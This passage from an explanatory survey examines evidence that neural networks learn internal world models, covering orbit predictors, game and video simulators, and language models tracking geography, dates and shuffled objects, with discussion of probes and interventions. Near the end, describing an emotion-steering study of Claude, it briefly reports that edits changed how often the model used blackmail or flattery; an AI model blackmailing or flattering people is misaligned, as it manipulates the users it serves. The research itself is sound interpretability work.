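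This version kept its advantage when the researchers changed the orbits without further fine-tuning. When they doubled the star's mass, for example, it scored 0.413, compared with 0.271 for ordinary training. But these results come from a single training run of each version, and a score of 0.544 still falls far short of recovering the force reliably. Better forecasting also did not guarantee better force learning. Training networks to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut the average forecasting error over five runs from 0.86 to 0.14, but Christou and colleagues describe its effect on learning forces as mixed.

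A network may therefore do poorly on the inductive bias probe because it lacks the state, holds it in a form that the new task does not exploit, or loses it during fine-tuning. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), which studies video generators, adds that a model may have learned a law of motion and still produce the wrong motion because it fails to carry the current state from one stretch of video to the next. Vafa and colleagues' result still matters to anyone who hopes to adapt a predictor to new scientific questions with few examples, but it is weaker evidence about what the predictor represented before fine-tuning.

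The training data may also not favor Newton's laws over other ways of predicting orbits. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares the orbit network to a person who can predict a ball's path without knowing mechanics, and argues that several world models can work equally well when the only task is to predict planets on regular orbits. Continuing an ellipse fails to predict motion in chaotic systems, such as three stars of similar mass pulling on one another, but Newton's laws still apply. Training on both kinds of system would therefore make a general force law more useful for prediction than training on regular orbits alone.

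## Video games learned from pixels: what is on the screen and what is not

Two successive positions are enough to predict a planet's next one, but the next picture in a video game may depend on something that happened minutes ago and left no trace on the screen. Researchers can therefore use games to test whether a network tracks hidden state over time, provided they choose variables that the screen doesn't show.

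Many times a second, an ordinary game program updates its variables according to the rules and the player's input, then draws a picture from them. A network can replace both steps by predicting the next picture from earlier pictures and the player's key presses. Researchers in this field call such a network a "world model" because it can stand in for the game, whether or not its activations contain a readable state.

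### Doom without the program

*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes GameNGen, a well-known early system that imitates the 1993 shooting game Doom. The researchers first trained an agent to play Doom and recorded its games throughout training, from random key presses to competent play. They then retrained Stable Diffusion, an image generator that makes pictures by removing random noise step by step. It learned from 70 million recorded examples to produce the next frame from the previous 64 frames and actions. When a person plays, the network produces 20 frames per second, and each frame becomes part of the input for the next.

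At first, small errors built up and the picture deteriorated after 20 to 30 frames. Adding noise to the past frames during training prevented this, as it later did for Liu and colleagues' orbits.

When people saw short clips of GameNGen and Doom side by side, they picked out the real game only 58% to 60% of the time. With three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they did no better than chance. But clips this short can hardly expose a mistake about something that happened a minute earlier, because viewers don't know what happened then.

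### What the network has to remember

At 20 frames per second, GameNGen's 64 frames of context cover about three seconds. Anything older can affect the next frame only if those frames still show some sign of it. Some game variables are always visible, while others leave no sign on the screen.

| Variable | Where a network can find it |
|---|---|
| Ammunition, score, position of a paddle | the current frame |
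| Direction of a moving ball | the last two frames |
| The player's location in a level | usually the current view |
| Damage to an enemy that shows no wounds | the frames in which the shots hit |
| Enemies killed in a room left behind | the frames in which they died |

Doom displays the player's ammunition as a number. A network can keep count for an hour just by copying the number from the last frame and reducing it when the player fires. The screen acts as its memory, so finding the number in the network's activations would show only that the network had read its input.

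An enemy's remaining health, by contrast, may not be visible on the screen. Suppose an enemy dies after three hits and looks unharmed until then. In one game, the player hits it twice, leaves for a minute and comes back. In another, the player has never hit it. If the last 64 frames and actions are the same in both games, GameNGen has to make the same prediction, although the next hit should kill the enemy only in the first. This problem didn't arise for Othello-GPT because its input always included the full list of moves.

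Valevski and colleagues found that GameNGen often continues the game sensibly anyway, probably by using indirect clues. For example, low ammunition and health suggest a fight has taken place, so nearby enemies are probably dead. But these clues can also mislead the network. If the player keeps shooting at nothing, an enemy may appear, because the agent in the training games usually fired when enemies were present. Shooting does not create enemies in the real game, but learning that the two go together was enough to predict the recorded games.

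A longer memory barely improved the pictures. The researchers trained versions that received between 1 and 64 past frames and measured how closely their predictions matched the real next frame, on a scale where higher is better. The score rose from 20.94 with one frame to 22.03 with two, presumably because two frames reveal motion, but only to 22.36 with 64. Older events may still matter in Doom, because the score averages over all the pixels of the test frames, and an enemy that wrongly comes back to life changes few of them. Training also rewards accurate pixels, so it may do little to make a network retain information about such an enemy.

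### Probing two Atari simulators

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) looked for game variables inside two networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the tokens of the next frame. DIAMOND generates each frame by removing noise from a picture, as GameNGen does. The variables were the position of the ball in both games, the position of the paddle and the score in Breakout, and the positions of the two paddles in Pong, all of which are visible on the screen. Their correct values came from the Atari's memory.

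Linear probes predict the ball's position in Pong with an R² of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average scores about 0. The table gives the best results for Breakout.

| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
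| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paddle and the score fail Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's "learned" condition, since an equally simple probe can read them from the raw pixels. The ball appears to pass, but the pixel baseline is doubtful. The pixel probe's score for the ball is far below zero, which means that it fitted chance patterns in its training frames. This can easily happen when a probe learns from 8,000 frames and each 64 × 64 colour frame contains 12,288 numbers. In principle, a weighted sum of pixels can locate the ball whenever it is in the empty space between the bricks and the paddle. If each pixel there is weighted by its column number, the sum depends on the ball's column. A better-fitted probe might therefore read the ball's position from the pixels too. Zhang gives no pixel baseline for Pong, where the networks' scores were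 highest.

Most of what the probes found in IRIS also came from its image compressor. Probes of the compressor recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.83, and probes of the transformer, which predicts the next frame, improved on this by only 0.02. Because the compressor handles single frames, its result is little evidence of what a network learns from prediction. Zhang suggests that the transformer may specialise in how things change over time, which probes for single frames can miss. Probing for the ball's direction would have been more informative, because no single frame shows it.

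Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had found. The size of the push correlated at about 0.97 with the change in the predicted tokens, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. But the divergence measures only how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved to the place the edit specified. A larger push in almost any direction would change the prediction more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The Othello experiments allowed a more specific test, because the edited board determined which moves should become legal.

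### A plan for pushing boxes

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) included the control that was missing from the Atari study. It examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around an eight-by-eight grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent learned by trial and error and had no separate component for simulating the game. It saw the complete board as symbols, so the unknown was what would happen next, as with Leela Chess Zero.

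The agent's activations form a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. For every square, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". These probes did far better than probes on the raw board. The comparison is partly unfair, because the raw contents of a single square contain little information about a route across the board. But it does show that the agent had moved information about the route into the activations for each square along it.

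Together, the predictions for all the squares form a plan, and the researchers watched it develop. The agent extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and dropped some that were blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plan came to match its later behaviour more closely. During training, the agent became able to solve more puzzles with this extra time at about the same stage as its plans became readable.

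To test whether the plan controls the agent, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short and a long route. In 200 of them the agent could walk either route, and in the other 200 it could push a box along either. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the "never" direction to squares on the short route, and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

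| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, directions from the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Walking, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Pushing, directions from the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Pushing, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits of the same size sent the agent the long way in about 30% of the walking levels, so 30% is the baseline for comparison. Edits along the probes' directions succeeded much more often and produced a specific route that the researchers had chosen in advance. This is good evidence that the agent uses these directions to choose its moves, though it is weaker for box-pushing in the first layer.

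### Pixels, vectors and variables

The Sokoban agent could check the whole board at every step. A simulator that draws only what the player sees has to store the rest of the game somewhere. *From Pixels to States*, a survey of game simulators by Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three ways of doing this.

Most systems, including GameNGen and DIAMOND, have no separate state and rely on recent frames. They can use what large video models have learned about how things look, but they learn the rules of a game only as correlations between pixels. A scene may also change after it leaves view. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), another survey, also attributes these failures to memory that is implicit and tied to recent frames.

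Other systems carry a learned vector from one frame to the next. *Playable Game Generation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses one in PlayGen, a simulator of Doom and Super Mario Bros. In theory such a vector can hold information indefinitely, but the network has to learn what to put in it, and important events may be rare. An early version of PlayGen did not give Mario his fire powers after he ate a fire flower, so the researchers trained it more often on the examples it predicted worst. They report that the accuracy of the game's mechanics fell by only 0.2% after 1,000 frames, or about 50 seconds. That accuracy measures whether the player's actions have the right effects, which a network can often get right without remembering a distant room.

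Li, Meng and colleagues consider learned vectors unreliable when the cause of a visible change is not on the screen. Their example is a blow that kills an opponent or only wounds it, depending on its remaining health. Researchers also can't read the health directly from the vector, which makes such errors hard to diagnose.

The third option is to write the state down as named variables, such as "health: 40". People can read and check them, but training a network on them requires recordings labeled with the correct values for every frame. Such recordings are scarce, and over 90 hours of them were collected for the survey from the game *Black Myth: Wukong*. A list of variables also leaves out much of what a picture shows.

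Storing more old frames does not solve the problem, because the world can change off screen. If the player demolishes a building and later returns, a simulator that looks up its earliest view of the place may put the building back. A boss that was about to enter its second form should have changed by the time it reappears, and no stored frame shows that change.

### Turning the camera away

Several 2026 benchmarks test whether video models keep track of what is out of view. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) had video models generate processes such as pouring water or melting ice while the camera turned away or something blocked the view. The models did poorly at continuing a process while it was out of view.

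*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one scene, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. The cat should be on the bed when the camera returns, but the models tended to resume the event where they had left it, with the cat still on the floor. The models had more trouble with changes in an object's condition than with changes in its location.

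The researchers first checked whether the camera had turned away and whether the object had come back clearly enough to judge, so that they would not blame memory for other failures. Larger models did not reliably do better. The video model Wan scored 0.66 on the state of returning objects with 1.3 billion weights and 0.62 with 14 billion. That difference is small, and because the score covers only videos with a clear return, the two versions may have been scored on different cases.

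A model can also score well without being properly tested. *MemoBench* (2026) checks whether objects reappear after leaving the view. No model scored above 0.6 for reappearance, but some got inflated consistency scores by producing videos in which the camera hardly moved. *World Observer* (2026) criticises such benchmarks for relying on another AI model to decide whether a reappearance looks natural, a check that can miss an object that looks natural but is in the wrong place.

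Some failures may come from the software that runs the network. Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, points out that this software often discards a model's working data after each request. This is harmless for a language model, which can recompute the data, but some video models hold data that nobody can reconstruct. Losing it could explain why a world changes between requests, though not why a cat stays on the floor within a video generated in a single request.

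### The same picture with two correct endings

A test with a known right answer avoids the question of what looks natural. *State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 pairs of cases that share a first frame and an action but require different endings. In one pair, a player tries to open a locked chest, and the first frame does not show whether the player has a key. The researchers told each video model the unseen fact and the rule in words, so the models only had to apply the rule and didn't have to remember anything.

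The best of 11 models got both endings right in 32% of pairs, and the best of the seven interactive models did so in 26%. MiniMax-H3, one of the two models that reached 32%, showed the right ending in 66 of 100 videos. It showed different endings in only 16 of the 50 pairs, and it got both endings right in all 16. In each of the other 34 pairs it showed the same ending twice, so one of the two videos was correct whatever the unseen fact was. Scoring single videos would have given it credit for 34 endings that did not depend on the state.

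These scores show that a model can fail to use a state even when it is given that state. Poor performance on an off-screen test therefore does not by itself show that a network has lost information.

### A ball that the encoder still represents

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examines the internals of V-JEPA 2, a video model rather than a playable simulator, to separate these possibilities. Its encoder turns the visible parts of a video into activations, and its predictor estimates the activations the encoder would produce for the missing parts.

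The researchers made pairs of short videos in which a ball moves across the screen. Partway through, they hid the strip along which it was moving. In one video the ball continued behind the cover, and in the other it vanished. They let the predictor fill in the strip and checked which of the two videos its output was closer to:

e = (distance to "ball absent" − distance to "ball present") / (distance between the two).

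If e is positive, the output is closer to the video with the ball. For one of three model sizes, e was positive in 92% of scenes just after the ball disappeared and in none about a quarter of a second later. Some trace of the ball remained, since e then averaged −0.030, compared with −0.094 when there had never been a ball. A ball that had stopped before it was covered lasted longer in the output, but e was positive in only 41% of those scenes on average.

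The predictor's memory also depended on how much else it could see. It was originally trained with 90% of the video missing. When Xie and Alanwar hid that much of the surroundings as well, the same model kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds. When most of the frame is visible, the predictor seems to fill a gap using the area immediately around it instead of earlier frames.

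When a box closed over a ball and moved away, a linear probe on V-JEPA 2's encoder activations for the box detected whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy throughout the 3.5-second test. This is not memory in the usual sense, because the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball went in. The predictor received the same clip, but when the box opened after half a second, the same probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes. Probing only the encoder would have suggested that V-JEPA 2 keeps track of hidden objects.

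Training quickly changed this. After 3,000 further steps on artificial scenes with containers, the predictor's output favoured the ball in every scene, for delays of up to 2.93 seconds. But it still favoured the ball in a hidden strip when the end of the video showed that the strip was empty, so it had learned to favour the ball by default as much as to infer that the ball was there. The extra training also raised accuracy on IntPhys, a test of intuitive physics, from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training without any containers raised it to about 94%, so the higher score was not evidence that the model had learned about containers.

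That result is a reason for caution about larger efforts of the same kind. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) released 1.5 million training examples, a model trained on them, and a 300-question exam on which people rated 14 video models. A better rating after such training could mean that a model tracks unseen objects better, or only that it is more familiar with that kind of scene.

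### Giving the simulator a state

A designer who wants a working game can train a network to predict the game's state instead of waiting for the network to learn it unprompted. In *StatePlay*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted five variables from the memory of the fighting game Street Fighter 3: the timer and each player's health and skill meter. They trained a network to predict these variables together with the frames, using each prediction to inform the other. Simulators without this addition let characters attack with no health left or use special moves before the meter was full. Predicting the variables improved the accuracy of the game's mechanics by 18.6% over the best alternative.

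Street Fighter shows all five variables on the screen, so the earlier simulators did not fail for lack of information. Naming the variables may have helped because they occupy few pixels but determine what happens next. The designer still has to label the recordings, and the network can still predict a variable wrongly. *GameDirector* (2026) objects to learned state prediction for this reason and enforces the rules outside the network instead.

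Zhang, Chan and colleagues did the same in their test with 50 pairs. An ordinary program stored the unseen fact and worked out the outcome, so MiniMax-H3 only had to draw it. This raised the share of pairs with both endings right from 32% to 92% without changing the model's weights. Just telling the model which ending to show raised the share to 64%, about half of the gain. But the wrong ending then often appeared somewhere in the video as well. Only 4% of pairs had both endings right and never showed the wrong one, compared with 90% for the full system. The full system still failed to produce both endings in four of the 50 pairs, although the program had worked them out correctly.

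Zhang, Qian and colleagues' *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) divides the work in the same way and can run at the speed of a real game. A simple game program tracks health, collisions and everything out of view, and draws the scene as plain blocks. A video model turns the blocks into detailed pictures at 60 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card. The designer can inspect or change any variable, and several players could share one world.

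An explicit state requires the designer to supply the program, the rules and the training data. Zhang, Qian and colleagues recorded 1,712 hours of matching plain and detailed video from four settings, and they train a separate model for each game. GameNGen needed no list of Doom's variables, and a network trained on ordinary video might learn regularities that nobody thought to write down. With an explicit state, anything the video model invents, such as a chest in a corner, lasts only if something adds it to the program's records. In both systems, another AI model can add it, within the program's rules.

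When a program supplies the state, correct video is also no longer evidence that the model represents that state, which is what the earlier experiments tested. If a wounded enemy in *Matrix-Game 4.0* dies at the right moment, it is because the program counted the hits, and the video model may represent nothing about the enemy's health.

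## Language models: tracking facts and situations in text

A program can supply the true state of a video game because somebody wrote down the game's rules. Large language models train on text about nearly everything, including invented places, outdated facts and mistakes, so nobody can write down the complete state of the world that text describes. Researchers can therefore test only narrow claims, such as that a model represents where cities are or tracks who has the key in a short story.

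These examples need different tests. Lagos is in the same place in every text, so a model can learn its location during training and store it in its weights. Who has the key depends on the story, so the model has to work it out from the preceding text.

### A map and a timeline from names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models with public weights. They fed it news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art, and saved the activations at the last token of each input. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The table gives R² for inputs that were not used to train the probes.

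| Names | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did only slightly better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", though not a model of how the world changes.

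They also saw how the map could be misleading. Suppose the network represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe can multiply each direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. This puts every place at the centre of its country, so the map looks good even though the geography came from the probe's labels.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out at a time. For each place in the missing country, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this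 weak evidence, because the network might have directions for regions that span several countries.

They also intervened on individual neurons to test whether the network uses such information. In one experiment, they chose a neuron in the smallest model whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences that named a work and its creator and ended "was written in 19", then held the neuron at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

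### How much the words already contain

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite this study as a case where more work is needed to show that a world model is "learned", because counts of which words occur together already contain rough geography. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did some of that work for the worldwide places and the historical figures. The control used static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers summarising which words appear near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the names.

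Such averages contain a good deal of information about location. The vectors for the names of eastern places are close to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while those for western places are close to "ucla" and "purdue", and those for southern places are close to "dengue". About a quarter of the names in the worldwide set also include a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

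A second baseline used vectors for Wikipedia articles instead of words, so two places with the same name had different vectors. The table compares both baselines with two language models on the names that have an article vector.

| Source of the probe's input | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
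| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors nearly match Llama-2 on dates. For places, they match Pythia on R² but have twice its median error, so R² alone overstates how good this baseline is. The comparison also favors the article vectors, because the right place is already identified for them, whereas a language model has to work out which place a name refers to.

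Barenholtz argues that most of the language models' advantage comes from sorting places into the right country. A predictor that uses only the average coordinates of each place's country reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlate with true latitude at only 0.35.

Another result in the same paper weakens this argument. Differences between countries make up 96% of the variation in latitude, so training a probe on the whole world does little to make it accurate within countries. When Barenholtz removed what the country could predict from Llama-2's activations and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what static vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore represents some geography within countries,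 most of which the static vectors don't capture. The R² of 0.799 for places in the United States also supports this conclusion, although information about which state a place is in might account for much of that score, and Barenholtz did not run the baseline on those places.

The hardest test left a whole continent out of the probe's training data. Every method, including the language models, then predicted locations there less accurately than always guessing the average coordinates. When a whole period of history was left out instead, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia, and below zero for the static vectors. The language-model probes therefore generalized slightly to dates outside their training data, but not to locations on a new continent.

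A probe may also need to look for a curve rather than a straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses Gurnee and Tegmark's data, but its probe searches for smooth functions of the date that a weighted sum of activations can predict, rather than predicting the date itself. Together, these functions trace a curve. In layer 16 of the smallest Llama-2 model, the method found such a curve for 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020, and a corresponding surface for places in the United States. The curve describes how the network arranges dates more accurately than a single direction does. It does not answer Barenholtz's objection, though, because vocabulary also changes gradually from decade to decade, so word associations could trace a curve too.

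### Shuffling five objects by hand

When facts change within a text, a model's ability to track them is harder to attribute to word associations. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies a simple version of this problem, in which a series of shuffles rearranges a row of objects. The hidden state is the objects' current order.

They write each shuffle as a list of destinations. The shuffle 42315 sends the object in position 1 to position 4 and the one in position 4 to position 1, and leaves the other three alone. The shuffle 12534 leaves positions 1 and 2 alone and sends 3 to 5, 4 to 3 and 5 to 4. Applying them in turn gives

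ABCDE → DBCAE → DBAEC.

One can also combine the two shuffles before moving any objects. The object in position 1 goes to 4 and then to 3. The object in 2 stays there. The object in 3 ends up in 5, the one in 4 ends up in 1, and the one in 5 ends up in 4. Together, the two shuffles are therefore equivalent to the single shuffle 32514, which turns ABCDE into DBAEC.

Combining shuffles matters because a transformer has a limited number of layers. If it updated the order once per layer, a list of 100 shuffles would take about 100 layers. But it can combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours and fours into eights, working on the whole list at once. Each layer doubles the size of the groups, so seven layers are enough. The same difficulty arises in Othello-GPT.

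A network can also use a shortcut to narrow down the final order without following any object. Any shuffle can be made by swapping two objects at a time. The shuffle 42315 takes one swap and 12534 takes two, which makes three in total. Whether the total is odd or even is the *parity*, and every order of the objects has a fixed parity. Five objects have 120 orders, so knowing that the total is odd rules out 60 of them. A network can find the parity by counting the shuffles in the list that take an odd number of swaps.

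### Telling the procedures apart

Li, Guo and Andreas considered four procedures that a transformer might use and worked out what a probe should find in each case.

| Procedure | Lists a probe can solve after layer l | Parity readable in early layers |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | up to about l shuffles | no |
| All at once | any length, after a fixed number of layers | yes |
| Associative (pairs, fours, eights) | up to about 2^l shuffles | no |
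| Parity first, then associative | up to about 2^l shuffles | yes |

They also predicted what an intervention should do. They took a list of shuffles and changed only the first one, which changed the final order. They ran the network on the altered list but, at one layer, replaced the activations at the first few positions with those from the original list. If the network then gave the original answer, those positions still held the information about the first shuffle that the rest of the computation needed.

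In the associative procedure with eight shuffles, only position 1 holds the first shuffle before any combining, so restoring that position is enough. After one layer, the first shuffle is part of a pair stored at position 2, and restoring position 1 no longer helps. The group containing the first shuffle is at position 4 after two layers and position 8 after three. The stretch that researchers must restore therefore doubles with each layer, whereas in a step-by-step network it would grow by one position per layer.

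The researchers trained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on lists of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The networks generally matched either the associative procedure or the version that finds parity first, though some fitted neither. Probes and interventions always identified the same networks as matching the associative procedure. The researchers found no sign of networks that updated step by step or did everything at once. In the parity-first networks, some attention heads attended to the odd shuffles, as one would expect if the network were counting them. Replacing activations in the middle layers of these networks could make them give an order with the wrong parity.

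Which procedure a network learned depended partly on the order in which it saw the training examples, even when the design and starting weights were the same. Pythia models already trained on ordinary text tended to learn the associative procedure, while those that started from random weights tended to learn parity first. Training a network on parity alone beforehand could also push it towards parity. The purely associative networks generally did better on lists longer than those in training. On such lists, the parity-first networks often still got the parity right after they had begun to get the order wrong.

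A parity-first network fits neither side's description very well, because it uses both a shortcut that ignores where the objects are and a structured procedure that gets the full order right. Someone using a probe could easily misjudge either type of network. Halfway through the computation, many activations represent something like the combined effect of four shuffles, which is not an order of objects. Someone who looked there only for the current order would conclude that the network was not tracking it.

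The experiment is better evidence of how networks track a state than of whether training on prediction makes them track one. Training gave the networks the correct order after every shuffle, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of an emergent state excludes any state that the network must output. Many other tracking problems can be translated into shuffles of five objects, so tracking the shuffles is at least as hard as solving those problems. This does not show that a language model uses the same procedure when it reads a story, a question that Li, Guo and Andreas leave open.

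### A grid that the model represents but cannot use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested ordinary language models on a state that exists only in the prompt. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words on a grid or along a line and never showed the models the layout. The prompt for a grid contained only a random walk, a list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before it. Earlier research had found that as the walk gets longer, a model's activations for the words reflect their usual meanings less and the layout more.

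Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four models with public weights, using two measures. One of them is the share of the total squared distance between words that comes from neighbours:

(sum of squared distances between neighbouring words) / (sum over all pairs of words).

On a four-by-four grid, 24 of the 120 pairs of words are neighbours. If the activations for all the words are equally far apart, neighbouring pairs account for 0.2 of the total squared distance across all pairs. If the activations reproduce the grid exactly, that share is about 0.04. The measured share fell as the walks got longer.

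The researchers then tested whether the models could use the layout. When they placed the walk inside the model's own reply, so that the model only had to continue it, the models reliably produced a neighbour of the last word. When they placed the walk in the user's message, the model had to give the next word in its answer, after a few formatting markers and the start of a reply. The models did much worse in this second condition, even though the layout was just as visible in their activations, if anything slightly more so.

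A second task required the model to apply a rule on the grid. After the walk, the prompt gave examples that paired a word with the one two rows below it, and the model had to complete a new pair. On the four-by-four grid, models got about 40% right, only a little above the third that a model could get right by guessing. The task has eight valid pairs, and the prompt gave six of them as examples, so only three words had appeared in neither the examples nor the question, and a model could pick one of those at random.

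When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, accuracy rose substantially, to more than 75% for some models on the small grid, so the rule itself was not the obstacle. The models may have failed because the words' activations reflected the grid less well when the words appeared again in the examples than they had during the walk.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if researchers can read it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. They infer inertness from poor scores and this weakening. A more direct test would copy the grid-like activations from the walk into the examples and check whether the scores improve. Still, the result is a useful warning, because a probe applied during the walk would have found a good map even though the model would have failed at almost any task that called for one.

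Transformers in general don't have this limit. The small network that Baumgartner and colleagues trained on walks through grids also had to learn a new layout from each prompt, and it used its map at least on longer walks, though it relied on a simpler rule of thumb on short ones. But that network was trained only on such walks, whereas an ordinary language model has rarely had to treat "city" and "wing" as places on a grid.

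### Testing frontier models from the outside

Researchers can run all these probes and interventions on Llama-2, Pythia or Gemma because the weights are public. The weights of the most capable models are generally private, so outsiders can test those models only by their answers.

Vafa and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024. Alongside the taxi routes, they gave language models puzzles about who sits in which seat. The latent state is the set of seating plans that the clues so far allow. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cat sit in a row of three seats. The clues "Ana is in seat 1" and "Ben is in seat 2" leave only one plan. The clues "Cat is in seat 3" and "Ana is to the left of Ben" leave the same plan, so a model that tracks the state should accept the same further clues in both cases.

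GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures this kind of consistency. No model in the study scored above 0.40 on compression or above 0.60 on recall in the distinction test. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the result mainly matters as an example of how inconsistent a model's states can be even when its answers are correct. In the Manhattan network, Beckmann and colleagues found that most compression failures came from later errors, not from a failure to recognise the shared intersection. GPT-4's low score could have the same cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the analysis relied on access to the network's weights.

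Lepori and colleagues found the same problem when they tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, which all write out long reasoning before answering. These models did much better than the smaller ones when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids, even after walks of 1,500 words. When the prompt gave the coordinates, both Gemini models were almost perfect.

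The researchers had worked partly at Google but did not have access to Gemini's activations, so they prompted the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk and used another copy of Gemini to check whether the description mentioned a grid of the right size. The models usually passed. This is a lenient test, since a description can mention a four-by-four grid even if the model cannot place any word on it. Still, the results suggest that the models often identified the kind of layout but failed to fill it in or use it. All four models date from 2025, so the scores don't show what the best models can do now.

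Another way to study how a model represents a situation is to have it write that representation down. In one task from *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026), a model must turn an unstructured record of someone's movements into a grid or a list of connected places. Anyone can check such a map square by square. But the model may build the map only because the task asks for it, so an accurate map does not show that the model would have used one to answer an ordinary question about the same text.

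Tests of real geography have a related problem, because a wrong answer to a complicated question could come from a poor internal map or poor reasoning. Bao and Qi (2026), in *UrbanGeoEval*, tested 18 widely used language models on city geography. They report that failures on multi-step questions often came from unreliable basic spatial skills rather than from failing to combine the steps. The models were also far more accurate about some parts of the world than others, as one would expect if they learned geography from what people happen to have written.

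### A developer's own look inside

The company that trains a model can examine it directly. In 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues published a study of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barenholtz describes the study and partly retests it. A character's emotion is a latent state of a story, and a writer can convey it without naming it. The researchers told Claude to write short stories about characters with 171 different emotions, without using the word for the emotion or a direct synonym. They averaged Claude's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for the other emotions. The resulting directions predicted what characters felt in other texts.

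The ban on naming the emotion was meant to show that the directions represent a concept and not just a word. The researchers had not released their stories, so Barenholtz checked this on 709 stories that another model had written for 12 of the emotions under the same instructions. Averaged static word vectors were enough to identify the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Even comparing each story's average word vector with the vectors for the emotions' names got 28% to 33% right. A story about despair still contains words such as "arrest" and "alone" when the word "despair" is banned, so the ban removes much less information than it seems to.

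Static vectors cannot explain everything in the Anthropic study. Some of its tests changed one quantity in a situation while keeping the wording almost constant, and an average of word vectors would hardly change. The researchers also edited the activations along the emotion directions, which changed how often Claude used blackmail or flattery. This is good evidence that the directions affect Claude's own conduct. To show that Claude uses them to follow a story, researchers would need to find that editing them changes what it predicts a character will do next. Outsiders can repeat the word-vector comparison on any set of stories, but they would need access to Claude's activations to repeat the editing experiments or test the effect on story predictions.

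## Why neither claim is easy to prove: the limits of probes, interventions and behaviour

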